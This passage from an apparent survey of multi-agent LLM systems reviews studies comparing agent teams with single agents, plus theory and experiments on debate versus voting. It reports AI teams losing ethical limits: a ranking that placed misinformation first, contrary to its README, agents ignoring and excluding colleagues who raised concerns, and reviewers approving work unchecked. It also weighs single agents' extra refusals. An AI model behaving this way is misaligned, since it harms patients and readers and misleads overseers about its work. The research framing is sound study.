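Cemri and colleagues also tried to improve ChatDev, the simulated software company. Clearer role prompts raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Changing the workflow to check the program against the overall objective raised it by 15.6 points. Many failures remained, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that making teams reliable requires changing their structure as well as their prompts.

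More recent agents still make some of these mistakes. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. The main errors were ignoring another agent's input and verifying work incorrectly. On SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, ignored advice was a substantial problem when the agent did not choose when to consult. Ignored advice was much less common on a second benchmark, so the mix of failures depends on the task and on how the agents communicate.

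### A requirement lost in the split

A team can also complete its task but violate a limit that a single agent would have respected. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten tasks required consulting proposals and two required software.

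One of the software tasks was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. It should attract as many views as possible while keeping misinformation below 5 per cent. In one pair of runs, the single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

In the team, one agent wrote a README file that promised to minimise misinformation, although the limit had somehow become 20 per cent. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which put the highest scores first:

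0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations and 20 per cent of the single agent's. The team's list also got more views, 4.1 million against 2.7 million, because false articles were more popular in this data set. Yet the team's formula contains no term for views. The formula would suit a list of articles for fact-checkers to review first, so the coding agent may have misunderstood what the ranking was for. Neither agent had seen the other's work.

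The consulting teams also lost track of the ethical goal. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering it. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns and then left those colleagues out of later messages. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

With Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored higher than single agents on the business goals and lower on ethics. Single agents refused more of the consulting requests, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but these extra refusals explained only about 22 per cent of the ethics gap in those tasks. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal gave teams an average of 0.38 and single agents 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1.

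With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics scores fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in consulting and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a medical task, but was still 0.142 in the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two GPT models. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send correctly formatted emails. The organisation's structure made little difference across 90 versions of the consultancy.

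### Hidden effort and shared blame

Economists have a standard explanation for why members of a team leave work undone. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studied workers who share their joint output when nobody can observe how hard each one works. Suppose each of eight workers can make a check that adds 1 unit to the team's output and takes effort equivalent to 0.3 units. All eight checks are worth making. But if the workers split the output equally, each gains only 0.125 units from their own check, so nobody makes one.

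No other way of dividing the whole output brings about the best level of effort either. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a proof for effort that workers can vary smoothly. Let *x*\* be the output when everyone works at the best level, and *s*ⱼ(*x*) worker *j*'s share of an output *x*. By working slightly less, *j* can lower the output by a small amount ε and save effort worth *c*ⱼ. The worker keeps up the effort only if

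*s*ⱼ(*x*\*) − *s*ⱼ(*x*\* − ε) ≥ *c*ⱼ.

Summing this inequality over all *n* workers makes the left-hand side ε, because their shares always sum to the output. At the best level of effort, the last bit of output is worth as much as the effort it takes, so each *c*ⱼ is about ε and the right-hand side is about *n*ε. The inequality therefore cannot hold with two or more workers.

Holmstrom's solution is to add a principal, someone outside the team who can keep part of the output. In the example, the principal could pay each worker 1 if all eight checks are made and nothing otherwise. A worker who expects the others to check then gains 0.7 by checking too. The scheme also has a bad equilibrium in which nobody checks, because a worker who expects the others not to check has no reason to check either. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that such contracts do not generally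 achieve the best level of effort when workers dislike risk.

This theory fits language-model agents badly. The harness can log every step they take, so their effort is not hidden, and they receive no share of the output. An agent that pursued the team's goal would value a check at its full worth of 1 rather than at one eighth. If agents with a common goal still leave checks undone, free riding is not the obvious explanation, unless training has somehow made them averse to extra work.

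Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, instead ask who is to blame afterwards. They count an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented it whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse when two or more agents are responsible. If three reviewers examine the login change in turn and any one of them can block it, all three are responsible when a faulty change goes live.

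They prove that a procedure can rule this out only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every possible course of events reaches a point where one agent can choose any of the outcomes. With two agents, one of them must have that power from the start. The theorem covers procedures in which agents act one after another and know what the others have done. A secret majority vote among the three reviewers rules this out without an elected dictatorship, but only because no reviewer can guarantee an outcome, so nobody is responsible.

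Giving one agent full power does not make it solely responsible, however. In Naumov and Tao's model of lawmaking, the US Congress can always get its way because it can reject a bill or override a veto. But when the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die, both are responsible, since the President could have signed it. To make one agent solely responsible, a designer would also have to take away the other agents' power to decide the outcome.

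### One manager and eight coders

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that agents in a team neglect things each would have done alone. The term refers to the agents' behaviour rather than to blame. All four researchers had worked on the earlier comparison of single agents and teams, and they reused its medical, news and consulting tasks to study what causes the gap between the two and what closes it.

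In the medical task, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program must catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000, and discharging a patient costs $500. If the program treats *k* of the 100 test patients, the average cost in dollars is

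[4,000*k* + 500(100 − *k*)]/100 = 500 + 35*k*.

The test set contains 28 patients with sepsis, so catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27. Even if the program makes no mistakes, that costs $1,445 on average. A budget of $1,000 pays for only 14 treatments, which would leave half the sepsis patients untreated. The agents are given both goals and must choose which one to miss.

The news task again requires a list of 50 articles with at most 5 per cent misinformation and at least 5 million views in total. Here, neither goal can be met, even on its own. The 50 most viewed test articles have only about 4.3 million views in total, and the test set contains only 45 accurate articles, so at least 10 per cent of any full list must be misinformation.

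Srinivasan and colleagues started with a basic software team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager split the task into eight modules and assigned one to each coder. The coders shared a folder of files but could not message one another. The researchers then changed this team in several ways.

| Change | What it involved |
|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could post in one channel, where the manager announced who was doing what |
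| Review | A coder could not finish until a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had approved the work |
| Safety review | The same, but reviewers had to consider how the work affected the whole system |
| Shared responsibility | Every coder was personally responsible for the system's safety and had to fix any problem, in any module |
| Escalation | Coders had to report safety concerns to the manager, who decided what to do |
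| Safety lead | One coder was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file |
| Safety document | The manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system before splitting the task |

The experiments used five Claude models, with about 30 runs for each combination of model and team. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught or, for news, the share of recommendations that were not misinformation. The next table compares some teams' average scores with a single agent's, in percentage points.

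| Model | Sepsis: basic team | Sepsis: group chat | Sepsis: safety lead | Sepsis: lead and document | News: basic team | News: lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 | −5 | +19 | +25 | −3 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −20 | −13 | −7 | −17 | −1 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −38 | +3 | +1 | −12 | −8 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −1 | +15 | +18 | −14 | −2 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | +2 | −5 | +6 | −15 | −4 |

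Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap in the sepsis task and the smallest in the news task. A designer therefore cannot use a model's capability, or its results on a different task, to predict how safely a team will behave.

The safety lead and the document together worked most reliably, including in the worst tenth of runs. The lead alone worked well in the sepsis task with three of the five models. Its results were uneven in the news task, where Opus 4.1's team did slightly worse with the lead than without it. The document alone gave modest and inconsistent improvements.

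The consulting results were similar. Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single consultant with a flat team of eleven agents and a hierarchy of twelve, and a language model graded the proposals for ethics. Opus 4.1's teams scored clearly below the single agent. Adding an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command raised their scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety document as well raised them further. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, and the other models showed smaller ones. The comparison excludes runs that produced no proposal, up to 124 of 150 in one condition, so it provides little evidence about how often agents refuse.

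### What the transcripts explain

To find out why the teams did worse, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run. It recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, discovered a harmful result, and tried to fix it, and whether any had left the problem to someone else or argued that it did not need fixing. It had to support every positive label with a verbatim quotation. With Mythos Preview, the basic sepsis team tested the program less often than a single agent, discovered harm less often, and was less likely to try to fix the harm it discovered.

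A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the safety gap these behaviours account for. The idea is to compare teams and single agents before and after allowing for the behaviours. In a regression over 1,054 sepsis runs, the safety score is

safety = model + arrangement + *aT* + *bD* + *cF*,

where *T*, *D* and *F* are 1 if any agent tested, discovered harm or attempted a fix, and 0 otherwise. Without the last three terms, a single agent scored 24.1 points higher than the basic team. Adding *T* reduced the difference to 18.4 points, adding *D* reduced it to 16.8, and adding *F* reduced it to 3.9. The three behaviours therefore account for 84 per cent of the gap, with attempted fixes accounting for the largest part.

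| Arrangement | Gain over the basic team, in points | Gain after allowing for the behaviours | Share accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

The document hardly changed how often agents tested or discovered harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made coders more cautious within their own modules, so it adds something that the lead does not.

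Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random, so the effect of each arrangement is causal, but the agents chose whether to test or fix anything, so the share accounted for by these behaviours is not causal. For instance, a model that already tends to put patients first might both attempt more fixes and write a safer program to begin with. The annotating model was also given each run's final score, which could have influenced its labels even though it had to provide quotations.

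In the news task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16 per cent of the single agent's lead, and the effect was not statistically significant. Basic teams discovered harm in about 7 per cent of news runs, compared with 27 per cent of sepsis runs, and Mythos Preview's basic team never discovered it in the news task. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the sepsis gap, but most of the news gap remains unexplained.

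### Why one safety lead did better than eight

Reviewers had the authority to reject a colleague's work, but only one piece at a time. Each module can pass review even if the assembled program misses most sepsis cases. Instructing the safety reviewers to consider the whole system did not reliably help, possibly because a reviewer often sees a module before the rest of the program exists.

A group chat spreads information without making any agent responsible for acting on it. In the sepsis task, it helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, perhaps because those models organised themselves better, but it did not help Opus 4.6.

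Under both the safety lead and shared responsibility, agents had instructions to make the whole system safe and permission to change any module. The gap often closed when only one agent had both, but it did not reliably close when all eight coders did. Instructions to care about safety were therefore not enough. It also mattered that a particular agent could not assume another would do the job.

This result resembles Naumov and Tao's conclusion that one agent should have the final decision, but Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the theorem does not predict it. The other coders could edit the shared files, so several agents might still have been able to prevent a bad outcome. The result also does not require selfish agents of the kind Holmstrom studied. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and a coder that leaves other modules alone is usually doing the right thing.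 The safety lead's instructions, by contrast, made the whole system its task.

For the login review, this would mean asking one agent to try out the finished login page and letting it change any part of the code. The specification would have to include requirements that no single reviewer covers, for example that a password change must end every open session.

### The single agent as the standard

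Srinivasan and colleagues count an intervention as successful if it brings a team's safety score into the range of single agents. This range includes single agents whose prompts have two extra sentences about safety, so that a team could not look better just because its prompts mentioned safety more. They chose this standard because a single agent has all the information and its developer has trained it to behave well, so its choices show how an informed and aligned decision-maker would handle the conflict.

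This standard is sensible for a developer who has tested a model alone and accepted how it behaves, but it does not show that the single agent's choice is right. In the earlier study by Shen and colleagues, most single Opus 4.5 agents used a simple method that defaulted to treating every patient. Treating everyone catches every sepsis case but costs $4,000 per patient, four times the limit. A hospital with few intensive-care beds might reasonably prefer a more selective program, even if it missed some cases.

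The standard also makes it hard to say when a team has become too cautious. With a safety lead and a document, Mythos Preview's team caught about seven more of the 28 sepsis cases than the default single agent did, a gain of 25 percentage points. Treating seven more patients adds at least $245 to the average cost. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the hospital is willing to spend per life saved, and the task did not include that figure.

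Some failures don't depend on this choice, such as the news program that ranked misinformation first, contrary to its README, which nobody wanted. When goals really conflict, the designer could state the priority in the specification, for example by telling the agents to meet the sepsis target first and then keep costs as low as possible. The team could then aim for what the hospital wants, even where a single agent would have chosen differently.

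## Debate, voting and how agents revise answers

The software teams in the sepsis and news tasks split one job into parts. A designer can also give several agents the same question and combine their answers, which helps catch mistakes when no program can check the result. The agents can vote immediately or hold a multi-agent debate first. Debate uses more tokens, and researchers disagree about whether it improves on voting alone.

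### One round of debate

Suppose five copies of a model read the shop's new login code and must each say whether a password change ends the customer's other sessions. The correct answer is no. A standard debate runs as follows.

1. Each agent answers alone and explains its reasoning.
2. The harness copies the answers into every agent's context.
3. Each agent answers again. The prompt used by Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, asks for an updated answer, "using the reasoning from other agents as additional advice".
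4. After a fixed number of rounds, the harness counts the latest answers and returns the most common one.

The survey *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023) reports that in early debate experiments by Yilun Du and colleagues, agents converged on a shared answer after several rounds and did better than models that corrected their own work. It also describes a related method in which one model questions another to expose factual errors. Some early papers also reported that debate beat a plain vote, but part of that advantage later turned out to depend on how the researchers extracted the answers.

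### Why voting helps

If each of the five agents is right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The vote is therefore right 68.3 per cent of the time, or 84.6 per cent with 25 such agents. But if each agent is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a vote of five is right 31.7 per cent of the time.

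Copies of one model tend to find the same questions hard, so their errors are rarely independent. In each row of the next table, an agent is right 60 per cent of the time on average.

| How the errors fall | Vote of five |
|---|---|
| Independent, with a 60% chance of being right on every question | 68.3% |
| All five agents always give the same answer | 60.0% |
| A 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half | 57.7% |

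In the last row, voting makes a correct answer nearly certain on the easy questions but lowers the chance of one on the misleading questions from 30 to 16 per cent. A designer who finds that a single agent is right 60 per cent of the time cannot tell from that figure which row applies.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss as a smaller number of voters. If the correctness of any two agents has correlation *ρ*, then *N* agents are worth

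*N*_eff = *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones, in the sense that the share of correct votes varies as much as it would with that many. With *ρ* = 0.2, five agents are worth 2.8 and a hundred are worth 4.8. Beyond the first few agents, it is usually better to make the errors differ, for instance by using different models or documents, than to add more copies.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that a large enough vote then almost always picks the correct answer, but its guarantees are weak for small teams. For five agents that are each right 60 per cent of the time, the theorem's small-team version guarantees a success rate of only 9.5 per cent, while the true rate is 68.3 per cent.

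### Debate as counting

Choi and colleagues' main theorem concerns what happens when the agents start to talk. In their model, an agent keeps a count for every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, it adds one to the relevant count for every answer it reads, including its own. (In statistical terms, the agent updates a Dirichlet distribution.)

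Suppose each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5 = 0.6. It then reads five new answers, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right.

| Right answers among the five | Probability | New counts | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3 and 7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | 4 and 6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 5 and 5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | 6 and 4 | 0.6 |
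| 4 | 25.9% | 7 and 3 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | 8 and 2 | 0.8 |

The average of the new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.6. The proof works for any numbers. An agent with total count *S* and belief *p* has a count of *pS* for the right answer. If it reads *n* answers that are each right with probability *p*, its expected new belief is

(*pS* + *np*)/(*S* + *n*) = *p*.

The belief is therefore a martingale, a random quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Any one debate may raise or lower the belief, but on average debate leaves it unchanged.

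The theorem is about each agent's belief, but the accuracy of the vote can still change. If the five agents in the example vote again after one round, their accuracy depends on which row of the table they landed in. Their average accuracy over the rows is 66.7 per cent, slightly below the 68.3 per cent from voting at once. All five agents read the same batch of answers, so an unusually good or bad batch affects them all, and their new errors are no longer independent.

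The result requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This condition holds when the agents are identical and all read each other. It can fail after the first round if three agents are connected in a line, so that the outer two don't read each other, because the three then have different evidence. If agents start with different beliefs, a collective version of the result still holds as long as they all read each other and have the same total count.

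A less visible assumption, that the agents count answers without weighing the arguments for them, probably matters more. Under this assumption, an agent that guesses adds as much to the count as one that quotes the line of code showing that old sessions stay open.

### What happened in the experiments

Choi and colleagues compared debate with voting among five copies of a model on seven question sets, including arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when every agent could read all the others' responses.

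| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Debate, three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The averages make debate look worse for Qwen than it was on most subjects. On arithmetic, Qwen's vote was right 99 per cent of the time and a two-round debate 76 per cent. Without the two maths sets, debate averaged 70.3 per cent and the vote 69.1. Llama's vote was still 1.4 points ahead without those sets. With three GPT-4 agents on four of the sets, debate and voting scored within 2 points of each other. When the agents had different professional roles, two rounds of debate scored 84.2 per cent on medical questions and the vote scored 82.4.

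How answers are extracted can reverse the ranking of debate and voting. When Choi and colleagues extracted answers to the school maths problems with a method from the 2023 work, debate scored 75.3 per cent and voting 67.0. When they told agents to end with the answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7 and voting 94.0. A single agent's score rose from 66.2 to 87.1, a larger gain than debate brought in any of these averages. Designers should specify the answer format before trying anything more elaborate.

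Choi and colleagues also checked the martingale by tracking the agents' average accuracy before the vote. From the first round of debate to the fifth, Qwen's accuracy hardly changed on four of the seven sets, but it fell from 49.4 to 40.5 per cent on formal logic. The first exchange may have lowered accuracy more, since a single Qwen agent was right 81.4 per cent of the time on arithmetic, whereas the average after one round of debate was apparently only 54.0 per cent. Counting predicts no gain, but it cannot explain a fall that large. Separate tests are needed to establish whether language models update their beliefs as such theoretical models assume.

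### When right answers turn wrong

Wynn and colleagues found losses in a wider range of teams. They had three agents debate for two rounds, using GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in ten combinations. The figures are the percentages of correct votes before and after the debate.

| Team | Common sense | MMLU | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
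| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Each test used 100 questions, repeated five times, so changes of a point or two could be chance. The loss of about 8 points when a weak Mistral agent debated two stronger Llama agents is less likely to be chance. The mixed team in the last row gained on two sets, so mixing models does not always lower accuracy.

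Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent switches from right to wrong answers by telling each agent to maximise its payoff, which was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The instruction did not reduce these switches, and in many cases they increased. Telling agents to aim for correct answers is apparently not enough to prevent the switches when the prompt also presents their peers' answers as advice.

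*SLMJury* (2026) reports the same problem when small models judge other models' answers. Three copies of Qwen3-4B with different amounts of randomness scored 87.0 per cent after debating, compared with 87.8 for one copy alone. Debates stopped when all three agreed, so the harm came from cases where they disagreed. In 35 to 40 per cent of those cases, a correct agent changed its answer in response to wrong arguments. The prompt's critique step made agents with the right answer less confident in their answers. *Judging with Many Minds* (2025) found that debate also amplified judges' biases, mostly in the first round, and that the biases shrank little in later rounds.

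Debate looks better when it is compared with a single model. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two different models that exchanged feedback once were more accurate than a single model in 19 of 21 settings, with an average improvement of 7.05 per cent. This is consistent with Choi and colleagues, who also found that most debates beat one agent. Two models may also have different knowledge, and a vote between two agents that disagree ends in a tie.

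### What can make discussion useful

In the counting model, agents need some signal that favours the truth over a popular mistake. The most reliable signal is a check from outside the discussion. Choi and colleagues simulated one by freezing an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average rose to 82.9 per cent, well above the vote's 76.9. The harness needed the right answers in advance, so the experiment shows what is possible but isn't a usable method. Some tasks do allow a real check. For the login question, the harness could change a test customer's password and test whether an old session still works. Choi and colleagues also tried two rules that don't need such a check. One made agents keep an answer that matched the majority, and the other made them adopt the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time. Both rules improved the debates, but neither matched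 the average of a plain vote.

Agents can also supply the signal themselves if they are good at finding errors. Liu and colleagues add a private critique to the model, in which an agent examines the arguments and adds *m* counts of its own. Let *δ* be the number of these that go to the right answer, on average, beyond the *mp* that its old belief would predict. With *n* peer answers that each count once, the expected new belief is

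*p* + *δ*/(*S* + *m* + *n*).

In the example with counts of 3 and 2, suppose the critique adds five counts, four of them on the right answer. The expected number under the old belief is three, so *δ* = 1 and the expected belief rises to 0.6 + 1/15 = 0.667. The same advantage in the next round adds only 1/25, because the agent has more counts by then. The agents' answers also become more alike, which weakens the vote. One or two rounds should therefore bring most of the benefit.

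Liu and colleagues increased *δ* through training. They had a model solve maths problems, showed it two of its own solutions, and rewarded it for a correct second answer. On four sets of problems, five Qwen3-8B agents trained this way scored 56.7 per cent by voting and 61.6 per cent after one round of debate. With ordinary training, they scored 54.2 per cent by voting and 53.6 per cent after debate. A designer who can only write prompts might ask each agent to find the first faulty step in every solution. Such a prompt needs testing against a plain vote, because the critique step in *SLMJury* shows that *δ* can be negative.

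### Confidence and diverse starting answers

People in a discussion usually give more weight to someone who sounds sure. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, let agents do this by reporting a confidence from 0 to 10 with each answer, and they weight the counts accordingly. Suppose an agent with counts of 3 and 2 reads three right answers with a confidence of 8 and two wrong ones with a confidence of 4. If a confidence of 10 counts as one full answer, its belief becomes

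(3 + 2.4)/(5 + 2.4 + 0.8) = 0.66.

If every answer came with a confidence of 9, the belief would stay at 0.6. Zhu and colleagues prove that if more confident answers are more often right, the expected belief never falls and sometimes rises. But language models are often confident when wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained their models to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence of other agents.

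Their other change was to start with more varied answers. The harness draws ten answers and keeps five, choosing as many different ones as possible. The share of Qwen's debates that started with at least one right answer rose from 79 to 91 per cent. The table shows averages over the eight columns of results that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 72.6% | 68.1% |
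| Ordinary debate, five rounds | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Debate with diverse starting answers | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| Debate with trained confidence | 74.2% | 70.3% |
| Both | 75.1% | 70.6% |
| Diverse answers, training without confidence | 73.1% | 69.3% |

The last two rows suggest that confidence adds 1 to 2 points beyond the gain from training agents to pick the best answer. The benefit of diverse answers is less certain. The harness generates twice as many first answers as the vote uses, so a vote over ten answers would be a fairer comparison. Selecting for variety can also replace several copies of the right answer with rare wrong ones. The supporting proof rules out this problem by assuming that more distinct answers never make success less likely. In ordinary debates, the correlation between variety and improvement was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

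For a designer who cannot retrain the model, asking agents for confidence scores takes almost no extra work, but agents should see one another's scores only if the scores predict accuracy. The designer can test this by giving the agents questions with known answers and checking whether answers marked 9 are right more often than answers marked 5.

### The opposing theorem

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat a vote. In their model, a hidden concept determines how likely each response is. An agent treats every response as evidence about the concept and combines the evidence using Bayes' rule. Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, compare this theorem with the martingale result and conclude that both can be right.

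The theorems differ because Hu and colleagues assume a correct seed, meaning that at least one agent starts with a response that fits the true concept better than any other concept. In the counting model, no response carries more evidence than another, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one.

Take three agents and the login question. Two say yes, with vague arguments that are each twice as likely if the answer really is yes. The third says no and quotes a line of code that is ten times as likely if the answer is no. If yes and no were equally likely at first, the odds in favour of no are now

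10/(2 × 2) = 2.5,

a probability of 71 per cent. A vote would have returned yes. But if the quoted line were only three times as likely under the right answer, the odds would be 3 to 4 and the group would lean towards yes. Having one right answer in the room is therefore not enough in this example, and Hu and colleagues do need further conditions before debate beats the vote.

The theoretical model also assumes that responses are independent once the concept is known, but copies of one language model that share a misconception would violate this. The theorem fits best where a wrong argument is easy to recognise once someone has shown the right one. A prompt can help by asking agents for evidence that others can check, such as a line number or a failing test, before they give a verdict. On recall questions, where agents can only repeat what they believe, a designer has little reason to expect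 a correct initial answer to win.

### Averaging opinions

Counting is a relative of older models of how people influence one another. In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is person *i*'s opinion at time *t*, such as the probability they give to an answer, and *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight they put on person *j*'s opinion. Each person's weights add up to 1. In the example with counts of 3 and 2, an agent that reads five answers also takes an average. It puts half the weight on its old belief and half on the share of answers that were right. In the next round, it puts two thirds of the weight on its old belief.

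If everyone influences everyone else, at least indirectly, and people keep some weight on their own views, the group reaches a consensus. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting opinions, so it can't be better than the best of them, and it favours people whom others follow. Suppose one agent gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and two others give it 0.8. The first agent puts a weight of 0.8 on its own opinion and 0.1 on each of the others, while each of the others puts 0.5 on its own opinion and 0.5 on the first agent's. The first agent's starting opinion then has five sevenths of the weight in the consensus, so the group gives the right answer a probability of about 0.37, although the plain average of the starting opinions was 0.6.

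Real groups often stop short of consensus. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen explained this in 1990 by letting people stay attached to their first opinion:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λ*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*) + (1 − *λ*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ(0).

The number *λ*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how open person *i* is to influence, and *λ*ᵢ = 1 gives DeGroot's model. If two agents start at 0.2 and 0.8, give their own and each other's current opinions equal weight, and have *λ* = 0.5, they settle at 0.35 and 0.65. A harness could encourage similar behaviour by showing each agent its first answer in every round. Disagreement would last longer, leaving more time to notice a lone correct agent.

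Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested how much weight agents should put on their own views. Seven agents judged whether 448 claims checked by the website Snopes were true or false, for up to ten rounds. Each agent reported a judgement *y* (1 for false, 0 for true) and a confidence *p*. The harness then computed a score,

*s*ᵢ = [*αp*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ]/[*αp*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σⱼ *p*ⱼ],

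where the sums cover the agents whose reports agent *i* reads. It set the agent's judgement to false if the score was at least 0.5. The self-weight *α* isn't a share of the total. With equal confidence, *α* = 0.75 makes an agent's own view count as much as three peers' views, and *α* = 0.5 makes it count as much as one.

Suppose an agent answers "false" with a confidence of 0.9, while four of its six peers answer "true" and two answer "false", each with a confidence of 0.7. At *α* = 0.75 the score is 0.59 and the agent keeps its judgement, but at *α* = 0.5 the score is 0.45 and the harness switches the judgement to "true". The table shows how often the final judgement was correct when every agent read all six others.

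| Self-weight *α* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 74% | 71% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 77% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| 1 | 77% | 80% | 82% |
| No formula, agents only read one another's reports | 74% | 76% | 75% |

Han and colleagues also varied how many peers each agent could read, and a self-weight of *α* = 0.75 gave the best accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and number of peers. They report only that the standard errors were below 9 percentage points, so this consistency is more convincing than any single gap in accuracy. Agents read their peers' reports before answering even at *α* = 1, so this setting does not show what happens without discussion. At low self-weights, groups more often settled on a wrong judgement with high confidence.

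The harness applied the formula, and the prompts did not mention *α*, so Han and colleagues' result supports limiting peers' influence when the harness combines answers. Telling agents to "trust your own judgement" is a different intervention, and it might work no better than the promise of a payoff did.

### Discussing only when it might help

Yoa and colleagues have agents discuss an answer only when the first agent is uncertain. This agent, the leader, answers alone, and the harness stops there if the model gave high enough probabilities to the tokens of its answer. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, another agent offers support, and a further one can act as an expert. Only the leader revises, so the agents do not all drift towards one another's answers.

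On 500 maths problems, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0 per cent alone, 86.4 with a vote of seven, 74.8 with an ordinary three-agent debate and 87.2 with this method. The method beat the vote by four problems and used about a fifth as many tokens. Token probabilities helped predict whether an answer was right. Answers whose least certain token had a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50.9 per cent when it was below 0.5. But on a set of harder problems, an ordinary debate among GPT-4.1-mini agents beat the vote, 86.4 per cent to 84.7. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues, who found that debate helps more on difficult sets, where the first answers vary more.

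All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them small, so newer models might defend correct answers better. Until someone tests them, a vote without discussion is the sensible default for questions with a short answer. The harness should collect every answer before any agent reads another's, because the agents can still discuss their answers later but are no longer independent once they have read each other's.

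If the five agents disagree about the login sessions, the harness can run a test with a real password change. If no test is available, it can show the agents the evidence for each answer without saying how many agents gave it. This might make them less likely to follow the majority, though none of these studies tried it. If all five agents agree, they may still share a mistake, and another round among them is unlikely to reveal it.

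## Who talks to whom and in what format

The five agents debating the login question all read the same code, so their messages could contain arguments but no new facts. In other teams, agents read different documents, do different parts of the work or check one another's output. What each agent learns in these teams depends on the topology and on what information the message format allows.

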